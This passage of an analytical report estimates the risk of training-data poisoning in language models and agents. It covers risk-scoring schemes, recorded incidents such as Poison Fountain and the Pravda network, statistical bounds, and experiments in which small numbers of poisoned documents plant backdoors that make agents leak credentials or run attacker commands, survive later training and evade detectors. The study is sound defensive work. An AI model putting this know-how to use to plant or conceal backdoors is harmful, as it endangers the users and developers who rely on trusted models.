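This scheme is poorly suited to a poisoned base model, the general model on which companies build their products. All ten features describe a finished agent and none concerns the training data, so the early draft's questions about provenance are gone. The model's developer also can't give it a single score, because the same poisoned weights score 8.6 in the chatbot and 9.5 in the coding agent, and the developer may not know what else customers have built.

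The formula also leaves out the number of affected products, although OWASP acknowledges that every agent built on a popular model can inherit that model's flaws. The multi-agent feature measures whether agents work together, so a thousand separate chatbots with the same backdoor still get a 0. In the library example, OWASP gives this feature a 1 partly because the bad code may spread to other agents built on the same framework. That stretches the feature's definition to cover spread across products, an important factor that the scheme otherwise omits.

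AIVSS is more useful to a company deciding how much freedom to give an agent. The company can't inspect the training data, but it can require human approval or remove tools, and the factor sum shows roughly how much those measures reduce the risk. It should use the severity band and ignore the decimals, as OWASP advises, because the scores only rank risks.

The order of OWASP's ten risks is not very firm. OWASP lists them by expert-assessed severity, with supply-chain risk eighth, but that risk ties for third in the scored examples and came out around the middle in a December 2025 survey of contributors. The average scores of all ten risks in that survey covered only 31% of the available range, which OWASP reads as a sign that the risks are closely connected. But averages also bunch together when respondents' disagreements cancel out, and the published summary, unlike the 2021 expert ranking,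 gives no measure of agreement.

### OWASP's risk rating and Top 10 lists

Unlike CVSS, OWASP's older method for rating risks in ordinary software includes likelihood. The scorer rates eight likelihood factors and eight impact factors from 0 to 9 and averages each set. Averages below 3 are Low, those from 3 to just under 6 are Medium, and higher ones are High. The scorer then uses a chart to combine the two levels into an overall risk.

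*Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues, 2024) applies this to an imaginary university assistant. The university fine-tunes an open model (trains it further) on its own material. In the poisoning scenario, an attacker uploads a doctored version of a popular dataset to Hugging Face.

| Likelihood factor | Prompt injection | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's skill | 6 | 6 |
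| Motive | 4 | 4 |
| Opportunity | 7 | 0 |
| Number of possible attackers | 6 | 9 |
| Ease of discovery | 9 | 3 |
| Ease of exploitation | 5 | 3 |
| Awareness of the weakness | 9 | 1 |
| Chance of going undetected | 8 | 8 |
| **Average** | **6.75 (High)** | **4.25 (Medium)** |

Poisoning has a higher impact score than prompt injection, 5.5 against 4.5, but both count as Medium. The overall risk is therefore High for prompt injection and Medium for poisoning, and Pankajakshan and colleagues suggest that a security team could address prompt injection first.

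Two of the poisoning scores look too low even for this scenario. Opportunity is 0, meaning the attacker needs full access or expensive resources, yet anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face. Awareness is 1, for "unknown", but the explanation describes the weakness as "hidden", which scores higher. For a frontier developer that crawls the open web, a scorer could give both a 9, since strangers can publish pages and researchers have described the attack in detail. That would raise the average to 6.4 and make poisoning a High risk too.

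Like a CVSS score, the likelihood score is not a probability, so 4.25 out of 9 doesn't mean a 47% chance. It also has the same weakness as the averages in the mobile-network study, because an attack that required access nobody could get would still rate Medium.

OWASP's best-known rankings are its Top 10 lists. The 2023 list for language-model applications, which Pankajakshan and colleagues used, ranks training-data poisoning third. A separate 2026 list for agents has no specific entry for training data but includes it under supply-chain vulnerabilities, which rank fourth. For the 2026 list for language-model applications, OWASP reportedly weights practitioners' votes at 75% and incident data at 25%.

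Under such a split, a threat that scores 8 out of 10 in the vote and has no recorded incidents gets 0.75 × 8 = 6. One that scores 5 in the vote and 9 for incidents also gets 6. This keeps poisoning from dropping off the list just because few victims would notice a backdoor. But when there are hardly any incidents to count, its rank depends almost entirely on how worried the voters are.

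## EPSS and the record of poisoning incidents

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given software flaw in the next 30 days. It bases this estimate on records of attacks instead of votes, which is possible because security companies have recorded millions of attacks on ordinary software flaws. EPSS covers only flaws with a CVE number, so it can't score poisoning, but it shows how much recorded history a likelihood estimate needs.

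### How EPSS learns from past attacks

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, describe how they built the third version of EPSS. Four organisations supplied records from intrusion detectors and honeypots (decoy machines set up to be attacked). The records show whether any sensor detected an attempt to exploit a given flaw on a given day. Between July 2016 and December 2022, sensors detected attempts to exploit 12,243 of the 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%.

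The model's inputs are 1,477 facts about each flaw, including the vendor, the type of weakness, the flaw's age, its CVSS answers, recent mentions on Twitter, and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. The model learned from a year of records which combinations of facts tended to precede attacks. Jacobs and colleagues then tested it on attacks from a later month, December 2022.

The first version of EPSS predicted attacks in the year after a flaw was published. Users found that impractical because they mostly decide what to fix in the next round of patches, so later versions predict attacks over the next 30 days.

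Any recorded attempt counts as exploitation, even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw. This choice strongly affects the rate, which is 6.4% here. Heaton counted only flaws with confirmed use by attackers and got about 0.4%. Counting attempts also limits what an EPSS score means for one organisation, because the sensors record attacks anywhere in the world. Jacobs and colleagues suggest combining the scores of all the flaws on a laptop to get the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of them, but the result is the chance that somebody, somewhere, tries one of those flaws.

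### EPSS compared with CVSS

The table compares rules for choosing which flaws to fix. The first two rows come from the December 2022 test and compare rules at an equal amount of work. The other two come from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* and compare rules at a roughly equal share of exploited flaws.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Exploited flaws covered | Fixes that addressed an exploited flaw |
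|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 9.1 or higher | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Highest EPSS version 3 scores | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| CVSS 7.0 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| Highest EPSS version 4 scores | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

A team that fixes every flaw rated 7.0 or higher covers three-quarters of the exploited flaws, but about 94 of every 100 fixes go to flaws with no detected attacks in the following month.

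Because EPSS scores are probabilities, their accuracy can be checked with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for an attack, 0 for none). Lower is better. EPSS version 3 scored 0.0162. Attackers tried to exploit about 4% of all flaws in the test month, so a forecaster who gave every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. EPSS did clearly better than that, but comparing its score with the worst possible score of 1 makes it look more impressive than it is.

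EPSS version 5, released on 15 June 2026, covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking 1. Empirical Security develops the model and sells support for it. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST doesn't share the underlying data, model or code. But the daily scores are public, so anyone with a separate record of attacks can test them.

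Even this record has gaps. Most of the version 3 sensors detect only attacks that someone has programmed them to detect, and they mostly monitor machines that face the public internet. They are less likely to detect attacks on medical or industrial equipment.

### What an equivalent for poisoning would need

An analyst first has to define the event being counted. It could be an attempt, a poisoned document in an archive, a poisoned training set or a changed model, and each would give a different rate. For example, the 0.13% from Graf and colleagues is the chance that one attempt reaches the training set, and it does not measure how many people try.

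The analyst also needs a count of exposed training runs. EPSS takes its denominator from the CVE list, which includes the large majority of flaws for which no attack has been detected. A similar list for poisoning would have to include runs that never led to a product, and record when and where each developer collected its data. The people compiling it would also have to decide whether a pretraining run followed by five rounds of post-training counts as one run or six.

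Poisoning is harder to detect than attacks on software. Jacobs and colleagues' partners operate hundreds of thousands of sensors, and an attack on a server often resembles earlier ones. A poisoned tutorial may look like any other tutorial, and a backdoor may stay hidden until someone uses its trigger. Developers would therefore have to examine even models that seem to work well, and report both what they looked for and what they found, so that a training run nobody examined isn't counted as clean.

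Nobody seems to have assembled such data. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's overview, found no incidence figure in several major 2026 reports, including the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity outlook and Stanford's AI Index. It does list at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between November 2017 and early 2018. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, labels training-data poisoning "Realized", a level above "Demonstrated" and "Feasible". For frontier models, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about attempts.

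### Activist tools

Poison Fountain, a service released in December 2025, generates deliberately flawed text and code that website owners can feed to AI crawlers. According to Futurism, a source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If so, some of them may know what their employers' filters catch.

Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 and found 564 different documents from three anti-AI sites. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and 55 came from a similar tool made by a blogger. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and the ten that contained code all passed a public code filter.

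AI companies could have collected many more documents, but they don't publish what their own crawlers fetch. Poison Fountain also generates new text for every request, so nobody can find its output by searching a dataset for a known passage. However, all 564 documents came from sites run by the tools' developers, and the one independent Poison Fountain site that Zhang and colleagues checked did not appear in Common Crawl.

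They also searched FineWeb, a public dataset made from Common Crawl, and found one Nepenthes page among 443 million documents. This was close to the 1.08 pages expected from their tests, since Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in the months they searched and 3% of archived Nepenthes pages passed their copy of FineWeb's filters. Researchers rarely estimate how much unwanted text would get into a training set and then check the estimate.

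It is less clear that the page was poison, since Nepenthes is mainly meant to waste a crawler's time. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on any of this material, and 14 documents with assorted errors and no common trigger would probably not noticeably affect a frontier model.

This research also gives some idea of how many people want to poison models. Nightshade, a tool artists use to alter their pictures so that they mislead image models trained on them, had 250,000 downloads within five days of its release in 2024. But in the Reddit communities that Zhang and colleagues studied, only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions people discussed or reported involved data poisoning. The developer of Poison Fountain wrote more than half of the posts in its forum. Many people may approve of poisoning while only a few maintain the tools, so the number of attempts could change quickly if one of those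 few stopped or a more capable person joined.

### Propaganda in web archives

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes the network as almost certainly intended to influence language models. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

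The 40,000 articles far outnumber the 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor in laboratory tests, but changing a model's view of a war is a different task from teaching it to respond to a trigger. Even if all of them were in a single monthly crawl of about 2 billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it. DFRLab expects them to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It couldn't test this because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, has a knowledge cut-off of December 2023, before most of the articles appeared.

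DFRLab did find older propaganda in that model. When its researchers typed in the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, Llama produced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times. A model could hardly guess a whole article, so the text was almost certainly in the training data. The test doesn't show whether Llama answers ordinary questions differently as a result. RT may also have written the article only for human readers.

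The same method failed for Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, builds many of its sites so that the article text appears only after the browser runs a program. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run such programs, and its copies of the pages that DFRLab checked didn't contain the article text. Graf and colleagues rejected automated web advertisements as a poisoning route for much the same reason. Glassbridge's press releases load normally, however, and Llama could reproduce one from Chinese state television almost exactly.

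### Claims about deployed models

In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) claim that text published to help users get around safety rules had entered the training data of DeepSeek's R1 model and weakened its refusals. They infer this from the model's behaviour and cite no confirmation from DeepSeek, and one of them wrote the text. The request alone might also explain R1's response, since attempts to get around a model's rules often work.

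*AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (OECD, 2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, describes a covert trade in planting false data and backdoors in large models. The entry does not represent the OECD's official views. Its summary was generated by AI from a news report and does not name an affected model or anyone who examined one.

Another case is often mistaken for training-data poisoning. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and ranked himself first. Leading chatbots repeated the story within 24 hours. A new training run would have taken much longer, so the chatbots probably found the page through live web search.

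### Malicious files and break-ins

Attackers tamper with public models and datasets, but the 2026 cases that Vectra AI describes involved ordinary malicious code that did not depend on a model learning anything. In May, a model whose loading program installed password-stealing software reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. In July, Hugging Face disclosed that a malicious dataset had run code on one of its own machines.

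The 2026 Miasma worm, a software supply-chain attack, belongs with these cases. (A separate tool, also called Miasma, sends crawlers to Poison Fountain.) Such attacks, like breaches at data suppliers, show that an intruder could reach systems where training data may be stored. To establish that the data was poisoned, however, investigators would have to compare it with a clean copy and find changes meant to influence a model.

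The distinction between malicious code and poisoning is less clear for coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) explains how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead an agent to run malicious code. An investigator who found only the code might record the incident as ordinary malware and never examine the model.

| Case | Did it reach training data? | Did it change a model? | Who established this |
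|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | In Common Crawl; use in training unknown | Unknown | Zhang and colleagues |
| Nepenthes | One page in FineWeb | Untested, very unlikely | Zhang and colleagues |
| Pravda network | In Common Crawl; use in training unknown | Untested | DFRLab |
| RT article | Almost certainly, in Llama 3.1 | It can recite the text; effect on other answers untested | DFRLab |
| DeepSeek R1 | Claimed | Claimed | Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator |
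| Poisoning trade in China | Alleged | Alleged | A news report, summarised by the OECD monitor |
| Hot-dog championship | Probably not | Probably only the search results | Inferred from the speed |
| Hugging Face malware | No sign of it | No sign of it | Security researchers and Hugging Face, cited by Vectra AI |

Poisoning therefore does have a history, which includes attempts and unwanted text in public archives. No case listed here is a deliberate poisoning that demonstrably changed a frontier model's behaviour, but the list is probably incomplete.

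### No known cases in 50 runs

A record with no known poisonings still provides some information about the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that developers have completed 50 comparable training runs with no known successful poisoning. If each run independently has the same probability p of being poisoned, the chance that none of the 50 is poisoned is (1 − p)^50. That chance is 61% if p is 1%, so a clean record would be unsurprising, but it falls to 0.5% if p is 10%.

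The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

After 50 clean runs, the bound is about 6% per run. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The 6% is a limit on what the record can rule out, not an estimate of the risk. If the true probability were 1%, or one in a million, 50 clean runs would still be more likely than not.

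Disputes over single incidents have a limited effect on the upper bound. If an investigator confirmed one case among the 50 runs, that bound would rise from 5.8% to 9.1%.

### When most cases stay hidden

The calculation assumes that someone would have discovered every poisoned model. If only one in ten would come to light, the chance that a run produces a known case is 0.1 × p, and the equation becomes:

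(1 − 0.1p)^50 = 0.05

p = 0.058 / 0.1 = 0.58

The same clean record is now compatible with poisoning in up to 58% of runs. The next table gives the upper bound for other numbers of runs and rates of discovery.

| Share of cases discovered | 20 runs | 50 runs | 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Half | 28% | 12% | 3.0% |
| One in ten | No bound | 58% | 15% |
| One in twenty | No bound | No bound | 30% |

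"No bound" means that the chance of a clean record would be more than 5% even if every run had been poisoned. With 50 runs, this happens when less than about 6% of poisonings are discovered.

Assuming a single rate of discovery is a simplification. The bound could be close to 6% for conspicuous poisoning, such as a model that writes weak code for every user, but the record may provide almost no bound for a well-hidden backdoor, which may be the more harmful attack. People have also had less time to find problems in recent models, so a training run completed last month is weaker evidence than one from three years ago.

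A developer could estimate its detection rate by planting backdoors in test models and counting how many its inspectors find. The estimate would apply only to similar backdoors in models that someone inspects.

### How the prior affects the answer

A Bayesian network needs the probability that the next run will be poisoned, which the upper bound doesn't give. To estimate it, an analyst has to combine the record with a prior, a judgement about *p* made before looking at the record. One convenient prior, the beta distribution, acts like a set of imaginary earlier runs. If *a* of these were poisoned and *b* were clean, 50 real clean runs change the average estimate of *p* from *a* / (*a* + *b*) to *a* / (*a* + *b* + 50), provided that someone would have discovered any poisoning in those 50 runs.

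| Imaginary runs in the prior | Estimate before | After 50 clean runs, all cases discovered | After 50 clean runs, one in ten discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 poisoned, 1 clean | 50% | 1.9% | 19% |
| 1 poisoned, 9 clean | 10% | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| 1 poisoned, 99 clean | 1% | 0.67% | 0.95% |
| 1 poisoned, 999 clean | 0.1% | 0.095% | 0.100% |

If every case is discovered, the first two analysts' estimates almost agree once they take the record into account. The fourth analyst's estimate hardly changes, because the prior already carries as much weight as a thousand runs. If only one case in ten is discovered, the estimates range from 0.1% to 19%, mostly because the priors differ. An analyst who reports a figure in this range should therefore also report the prior and the assumed discovery rate.

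### Why past runs may not resemble future ones

Fifty runs may provide less information than fifty independent trials. Many developers use the same Common Crawl archives, so poison in one archive could reach several models. Runs at the same company are also linked when one model generates training data for its successor. In an extreme case, the runs form ten groups of five, and either all the runs in a group are poisoned or none are. There are then only ten independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 5.8% to 26%, even if every poisoning is discovered.

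Exposure also changes over time. Training data collected in 2023 could not contain anything from Poison Fountain and would contain very little from the Pravda network. If 40 of the 50 runs predate a given attack, only the other ten are evidence about it, which again gives a bound of 26%. Defences change too, so a developer that adopts better filters may face a lower risk than the old record suggests.

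EPSS has the same problem on a smaller scale. Empirical Security reports that version 3 lost a little accuracy over two years. Its developers could measure the decline and train a replacement because they now observe attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month. A poisoning estimate could become just as outdated without anyone noticing, because there are no confirmed cases to check it against.

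## Poisoning experiments: what they measure and what they leave out

The incident record contains no confirmed poisoning of a frontier model, so the best substitute is a smaller model that researchers have poisoned themselves. Hardly any experiment follows the poison all the way from a web page to a finished product. An analyst therefore has to divide the route into stages and find evidence for each one:

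P(hidden backdoor | attempt) = P(gets in | attempt) × P(learned | gets in) × P(survives | learned) × P(missed | survives)

For an attack to succeed, the poison has to get into the training data, the model has to learn the behaviour, the behaviour has to survive later training, and the developer's checks have to miss it. The probability of each step is conditional on the earlier steps having happened with the same poison. This is the main difficulty in estimating the probabilities, because researchers used different backdoors to study different stages.

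### Getting into the dataset

Carlini and colleagues estimated the cost of this stage in 2023. They calculated that $60 spent on expired domains would poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of 400 million captioned images, according to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). That share is about 40,000 images. They also estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent as about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset.

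Wikipedia matters less in newer datasets. Graf and colleagues report that it supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so altering 6.5% of it would affect about 0.004% of the dataset. The comparison is rough because one estimate counts text and the other counts documents.

Planted comments are a wider route, which Graf and colleagues estimated at 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The scarcity of pages with comments reduces this figure the most, followed by filtering. Rules about a document's form kept 28.8% of the pages with planted comments, language rules kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest, leaving 5.5% overall.

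Developers and site owners can do a lot to lower this probability. Developers could close this route almost completely by stripping out comments before extracting the text. Site owners could require a login to comment. Graf and colleagues tested private copies of WordPress, which runs 85% of the pages with comments, and its default settings let anyone post.

### Learning from 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, except for some of the smaller models, which received half or twice as much. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained each configuration three times.

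Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to make the model produce gibberish after a fixed trigger phrase. They measured success by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, the next token is about as hard to guess as a draw from 50 equally likely ones. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough.

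Unlike most poisoning experiments, this one included enough training runs to estimate the attack's chance of success per run. The attack succeeded in all 24 runs with 250 poisoned documents. If the runs are independent, the 95% lower bound on its chance of success is 0.05^(1/24), or 88%. It failed in all 24 runs with 100 poisoned documents, which gives an upper bound of 12%. The attack goes from usually failing to usually working somewhere between 100 and 250 documents.

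Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training, regardless of their share. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

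These experiments leave open whether the number of poisoned documents matters or the total amount of poisoned text. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The comments that Graf and colleagues simulated averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. If the amount of text matters, an attacker would need about 8,400 such comments in the training set instead of 250, and would have to try more than 6 million random pages instead of 190,000.

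### Why the poisoned share misleads

Before these results, researchers usually expressed the amount of poison an attacker needs as a share of the dataset, such as 0.1%. On that view, large models are safer because the attacker has to produce more poison. The table compares the two assumptions, starting from the 250 documents in the 600-million-parameter model's dataset. The last row uses the 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI gives as a minimum for GPT-6 Astra.

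| Training data | Documents needed if the share must stay the same | Documents needed if the number stays the same | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | 5,400 | 250 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 208,000 | 250 | 0.000004% |

If the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same, the attack is no harder against the largest dataset than against the smallest. A scorer who judged it by the poisoned share would think it more than 800 times harder. At a success rate of 0.13% per comment, that scorer would think the attacker had to try about 155 million pages instead of 190,000, which could easily change a rating for attack complexity. The scorer should therefore consider how many documents the attacker can insert and ignore the dataset's size.

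The last row is an extrapolation that assumes the pattern holds for a dataset 38 times larger than any Souly and colleagues tested. They suggest the pattern arises because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution, but nobody has shown how far that continues.

For poison meant to make a model worse at everything, the share is still the better measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training data without any trigger and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

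Δ ≈ C × ε^a

If *a* were 1.5, for example, reducing the share tenfold would reduce the damage about 32-fold. A few hundred bad documents would then do almost no damage in a frontier dataset, and the same is probably true of most of Poison Fountain's output.

The exponent is hard to predict. If training responded smoothly to the poison, *a* would normally be 2, because the model's parameters would shift in proportion to ε, and a small shift away from the best values raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of training. In a simplified mathematical model, Halder and colleagues get either q/(q + 2) or 2 − 2/q, depending on whether data is limited or plentiful relative to the number of dimensions, where a larger q means fewer extreme examples in the data. For q = 4, these give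 0.67 and 1.5, so an exponent measured on one model may be badly wrong for another.

### Backdoors that make an agent act

An agent poisoned to leak data or run an untrusted program can do much more harm than one that produces gibberish, which is mostly a nuisance. Training these more harmful behaviors into an agent may also take more poisoned data.

Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned agents with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters on recordings of customer-service and web-browsing tasks. They counted an attack as successful if the agent sent sensitive data to the attacker's address. A small number of poisoned recordings made an agent do this more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. The tests with manipulated practice environments used 200 poisoned recordings out of 4,000 in one case and 1,242 out of 54,000 in the other. The 200 is close to Souly and colleagues' 250, but it makes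 up 5% of the recordings, a share about 30,000 times larger than theirs.

At Microsoft, Minnich and colleagues studied the same stage for coding agents, where poisoning can let an outsider run programs on the user's machine.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could get the same result by poisoning only the pretraining data. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that issue commands to a computer. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text that already occurs on the target's machines, such as a company's name in a file path, much like the trigger in the freight example.

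Hu and colleagues let the largest agent try each prompt 32 times and counted a success if any attempt produced the attacker's command. By this measure, the agent issued the command on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% with the rare one. A 92.7% success rate over 32 attempts is compatible with a rate as low as 8% per attempt. Counting success over 32 attempts is reasonable if the attacker can wait while many people use the agent, but not if the attacker has only one chance.

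The 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, and the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. These documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens in all, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. A similar amount of poisoned text therefore reliably taught models to produce gibberish but gave an agent only a weak backdoor. The agent result comes from one training run with the rare trigger, which was the weaker one, so it isn't conclusive, but a scorer shouldn't assume that 250 documents are enough for every behaviour.

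*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes the experiment that most resembles the freight example. Coding agents modified themselves to do better on a benchmark of practice tasks, some of which rewarded insecure code. The contaminated agents later failed to check certificates properly in unrelated programs that connected to a website. They still completed the tasks, so a user who checked only whether the program worked would not have noticed the problem.

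### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, continues with training on preference data and ends with reinforcement learning on practice tasks. Any of these steps might erase a backdoor, but the experiments have produced conflicting results on how often this happens.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained already backdoored coding models further on clean tasks. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during fine-tuning and followed it with clean preference training. The table compares these results with Hu and colleagues' results for the 4-billion-parameter agent with the ordinary trigger, and with Graf and colleagues' results for a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

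| Study | What the trigger or poison causes | Clean training afterwards | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues (3, 7 and 30 billion parameters) | Agent leaks credentials | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 7%, 20% and 8% |
| Hu and colleagues | Agent runs attacker's program | Preference training, then reinforcement learning | 92.0% | 92.7% |
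| *Sequential Data Poisoning* | Model obeys harmful requests | Preference training | Over 90% | No visible effect of the trigger |
| Graf and colleagues | Model favours one brand | Fine-tuning | 19.0 points above a clean model | 2.6 points above |

The second and third rows seem to contradict each other, since both groups used preference data from the same public collection. A likely explanation is that this data trains models to refuse harmful requests, which directly counters a backdoor that makes a model obey them but has little to do with one that makes an agent run a command. If so, clean training removes a backdoor mainly when it covers the same behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't count on that overlap.

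In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning caused nearly all of the reduction in the attack's success rate. It lowered the rate to 8%, 20% and 7%, and reinforcement learning changed each result by at most one percentage point. They tested 100 triggered cases per model, so a result of 7% is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 14%. In a harder test, where the trigger appeared at the earliest opportunity, the success rate on the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Nobody has explained the rise, which may be due to chance.

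The 20% in the table is too low for a skilled attacker. When Zhan and colleagues altered the 7-billion-parameter model beforehand so that the backdoor would withstand further training, 74% of attacks succeeded after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The difference matters most to companies that build on someone else's model, as the coding company Cursor did when it based Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Poisoning such a model may also be cheap. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100.

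Researchers also disagree about the effect of model size. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, larger models kept more of the backdoor, with final success rates of 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, retained about 40% of the poison's effect after fine-tuning, while the one with 1.3 billion retained about 14%. But this decline occurred entirely below 709 million parameters. Between 709 million and 1.3 billion, the remaining effect rose slightly at all three doses, though the changes are small enough to be noise. Hu and colleagues tested only models with at least 600 million parameters, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to.

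Whether a model learns a backdoor can't always be separated from whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, and the backdoor appeared. Dividing the success rate after fine-tuning by the rate before it would give a "survival probability" above 1. For this kind of backdoor, an analyst should combine the two stages and estimate the probability that poison in the pretraining data leads to a backdoor in the finished agent.

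### Whether checks miss it

Ordinary tests of ability miss these backdoors almost completely. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in Hu and colleagues' experiment averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. On tasks resembling the attack but without the trigger, the finished agents issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts. A tester who recorded every command would need thousands of attempts on the right kind of task to see a few cases.

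Boisvert and colleagues tried four guardrail models, which are meant to spot malicious behaviour, and one detector that examines a model's weights. None of these more specialised checks detected or prevented the attack. Screening the training data either failed to stop it or raised too many false alarms to be practical.

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that had more success. It relies on three signs of a backdoor:

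- The trigger captures the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much more predictable.
- The model tends to recite fragments of the poisoned data, sometimes including the trigger.
- Partial or damaged versions of the trigger often work too.

The scanner makes the model output memorised text, then picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce the signs of a backdoor. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with planted backdoors, and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms.

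The third sign does not hold for every backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested phrases that looked similar to their trigger and found that the models mostly ignored them. A trigger's precision probably depends on how the attacker trains the model, so a careful attacker might be able to remove this sign.

Microsoft's scanner needs the model's weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. The freight-company backdoor would be harder to detect, because the model writes different insecure code each time. Microsoft describes planting its test backdoors through fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well a model would recite a few hundred documents that it saw once among trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

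Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms if poisoned models are rare. Suppose 1% of models have a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of these and flags 2% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 90 with a backdoor and 198 without one, so only 31% of the alarms would be real. A developer would need a way to confirm an alarm before throwing away months of training.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) covers a related threat, in which an attacker edits a finished model directly. Changing fewer than ten neurons was enough to plant a backdoor, but frontier AI agents could spot the unusual edits. This is encouraging for a company checking a downloaded model, but the result probably doesn't carry over to data poisoning, because ordinary training changes weights throughout the model and leaves no small set of edits to find.

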